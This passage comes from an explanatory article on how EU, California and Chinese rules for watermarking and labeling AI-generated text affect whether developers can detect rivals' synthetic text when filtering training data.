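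An American nonprofit such as Common Crawl might have more trouble getting access. Anthropic's list includes "EU civil society groups", while the code refers to civil society organizations in general. Common Crawl could argue that it supports independent research, but neither document makes clear whether that is enough. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time, but doesn't say whether this will include rivals.

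OpenAI and Google, the other two large developers that watermark text, do not offer rivals any more than this. OpenAI also accepts applications mainly from researchers and academic institutions. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* is for journalists and verification professionals, and describes a tool for images, audio and video. The marketing agency Opace found on October 30, 2026 that Google's public checking tools did not accept text. This did not necessarily breach EU law, because Google's older systems had until December 2 to comply.

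### How many developers have complied

Roughly 190 organizations had signed the EU code by August 2026. Many were not AI developers, because the code has a separate section for companies that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts. The publication Indicator counted only 82 that had signed the section for providers. By November 18, the European Commission listed 266 organizations, 103 of which had signed the section for providers.

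The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much web text the code covers. The providers that signed it include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI have not signed. Article 50(2) still applies to them if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they have not promised to meet the February deadline.

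Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Seven did not appear to have one. Of those that did, only one had a detector that recognized every test image made with its own AI tool.

These results show how slowly companies have opened their detectors, but little about text. The accuracy result concerns images, and the study left out Anthropic because Claude does not generate photorealistic images or video. A company could also follow the EU code without making its text detector public, as long as it gave verified experts access. The researchers chose companies large enough to fall under California's law, which had no transition period.

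### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's section for providers described the two sets of rules as aligned. They are broadly aligned for images, video and audio, but California's marking and detection duties do not cover text, even though the law's definition of generative AI does. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, legislators removed the word "text" from the provisions on companies' duties.

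The original version of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) would have been more useful to rivals than the EU code if it had covered text. It required companies to offer a free public detector that other software could query automatically. Companies could limit access only for reasons such as a demonstrable security risk. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, so a company that failed to offer a detector for a year would owe about $1.8 million.

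California amended the law within weeks. A bill that took effect on September 30 extended it from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative AI system available to the public in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A June analysis for the California State Assembly had described the proposed changes as minor adjustments, such as renaming the detector a "disclosure verification tool". Extending the law to text would have been a much larger change, so it probably still excludes text.

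Lawmakers could deal with open-weight models by following a California rule. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment bars websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering systems that fail to add the required marks. A similar rule for text could cover models whose developers have no chatbot of their own, but not copies people have already downloaded.

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require many AI services to put a visible notice in or beside the text they generate. Files must also carry metadata that identifies the provider. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them, and developers have no duty to offer outsiders a detector.

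Anyone can read a visible notice without a key, so a developer could find labeled pages with a simple search. But a user can delete the notice when copying the text. A provider may also supply text without a notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

Online platforms in China must add their own labels when a file's metadata, a user's declaration or other evidence suggests that AI made a post. These labels could be more useful than the original notice for filtering a corpus, because they may stay on a page after that notice has gone. But platforms also label posts that they only suspect of being synthetic, so a developer that deleted all labeled text would lose some human writing.

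| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the duties cover text? | Yes, above 200 tokens under the code | No | Yes |
| Main mark for plain text | Watermark | None | Visible notice |
| Must outsiders get a text detector? | Yes, but signatories may admit only verified experts | No | No |
| Can a rival check a whole corpus? | No clear right | No | Only by searching for visible labels |

### A detector as a condition of release

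Some researchers wanted a stricter law. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* (2023), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing a model to the public. They also wanted anyone to be able to use the detector to check whether the model had produced all or part of a text or image. Dino Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the group that wrote the EU code's section for providers.

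This proposal would give rivals much more than the code does, because the text detector would be open to everyone. It would apply to models as well as finished products, so developers of open-weight models would need detectors too. They could not rely on an ordinary watermark, but they might be able to supply a classifier trained on the model's output, like the one Nakajima and Mizuno built for Muse-Glimmer. The classifier might do much worse once users had fine-tuned the model.

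The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reliable. OpenAI's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology. If the law required detectors to find 95% of passages that length, OpenAI would have to strengthen its watermark, which might lower the quality of the text somewhat, or keep its models off the market. A detector that met only a 50% requirement would miss too much to reassure a teacher, although it could still be useful for filtering a corpus.

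A public detector could also allow too few queries for anyone to scan a corpus with it. The proposal was meant to help people check individual items, and a developer could comply by offering a website that accepted one text at a time.

When Google signed a separate EU code for general-purpose models in July 2025, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the AI Act risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly concerned about requirements that could expose trade secrets. That concern would apply strongly to a law that made developers hand over watermark keys, but much less to one that made them test text on their own machines.

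### What a law about training data would need

Existing laws on training data require disclosure but not filtering. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish information about their training data, including whether they used synthetic data generation, as the law firm Cooley (2024) explains. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with a section on synthetic data they created for training. Neither rule requires developers to identify synthetic text they collected from the web by accident, which they could not do reliably without their rivals' help.

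A law meant to solve that problem would have to give AI developers the right to access each other's detection tools for filtering. It would also have to limit what they could do with the results, so that a rival could not use them for distillation.

The law would also need a way to check billions of pages. Regulators could require each provider to run its detector on every major public crawl and submit a list of the pages it flagged, as with the public labels described earlier. This requirement would prevent any developer within the law's reach from using its rivals' labels while withholding its own.

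A list of flagged pages is much more useful when it comes with the detector's error rates. Signatories of the EU code must already measure how often their detectors are wrong and show their documentation to the authorities on request. A training-data law could require them to publish those figures for each language and length of text, so developers could decide which flags to trust.

Covering all synthetic text would be much harder. Lawmakers could extend the marking duty to translations and to the developers of open-weight models, but they can't add a watermark to text already on the web. To help detect that text, a law could require developers to supply samples from their older models as training data for classifiers.

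Lawmakers would also need a reason to intervene. Article 50(2) aims to protect people from deception and preserve trust in information, and its stated aims don't include cleaner training data. The evidence that moderate amounts of synthetic text seriously damage large models is still weak, and much of the harm would fall on developers themselves. The case for a law would be stronger if contaminated training data also harmed the public, for example by spreading false medical claims from one company's models to another's.
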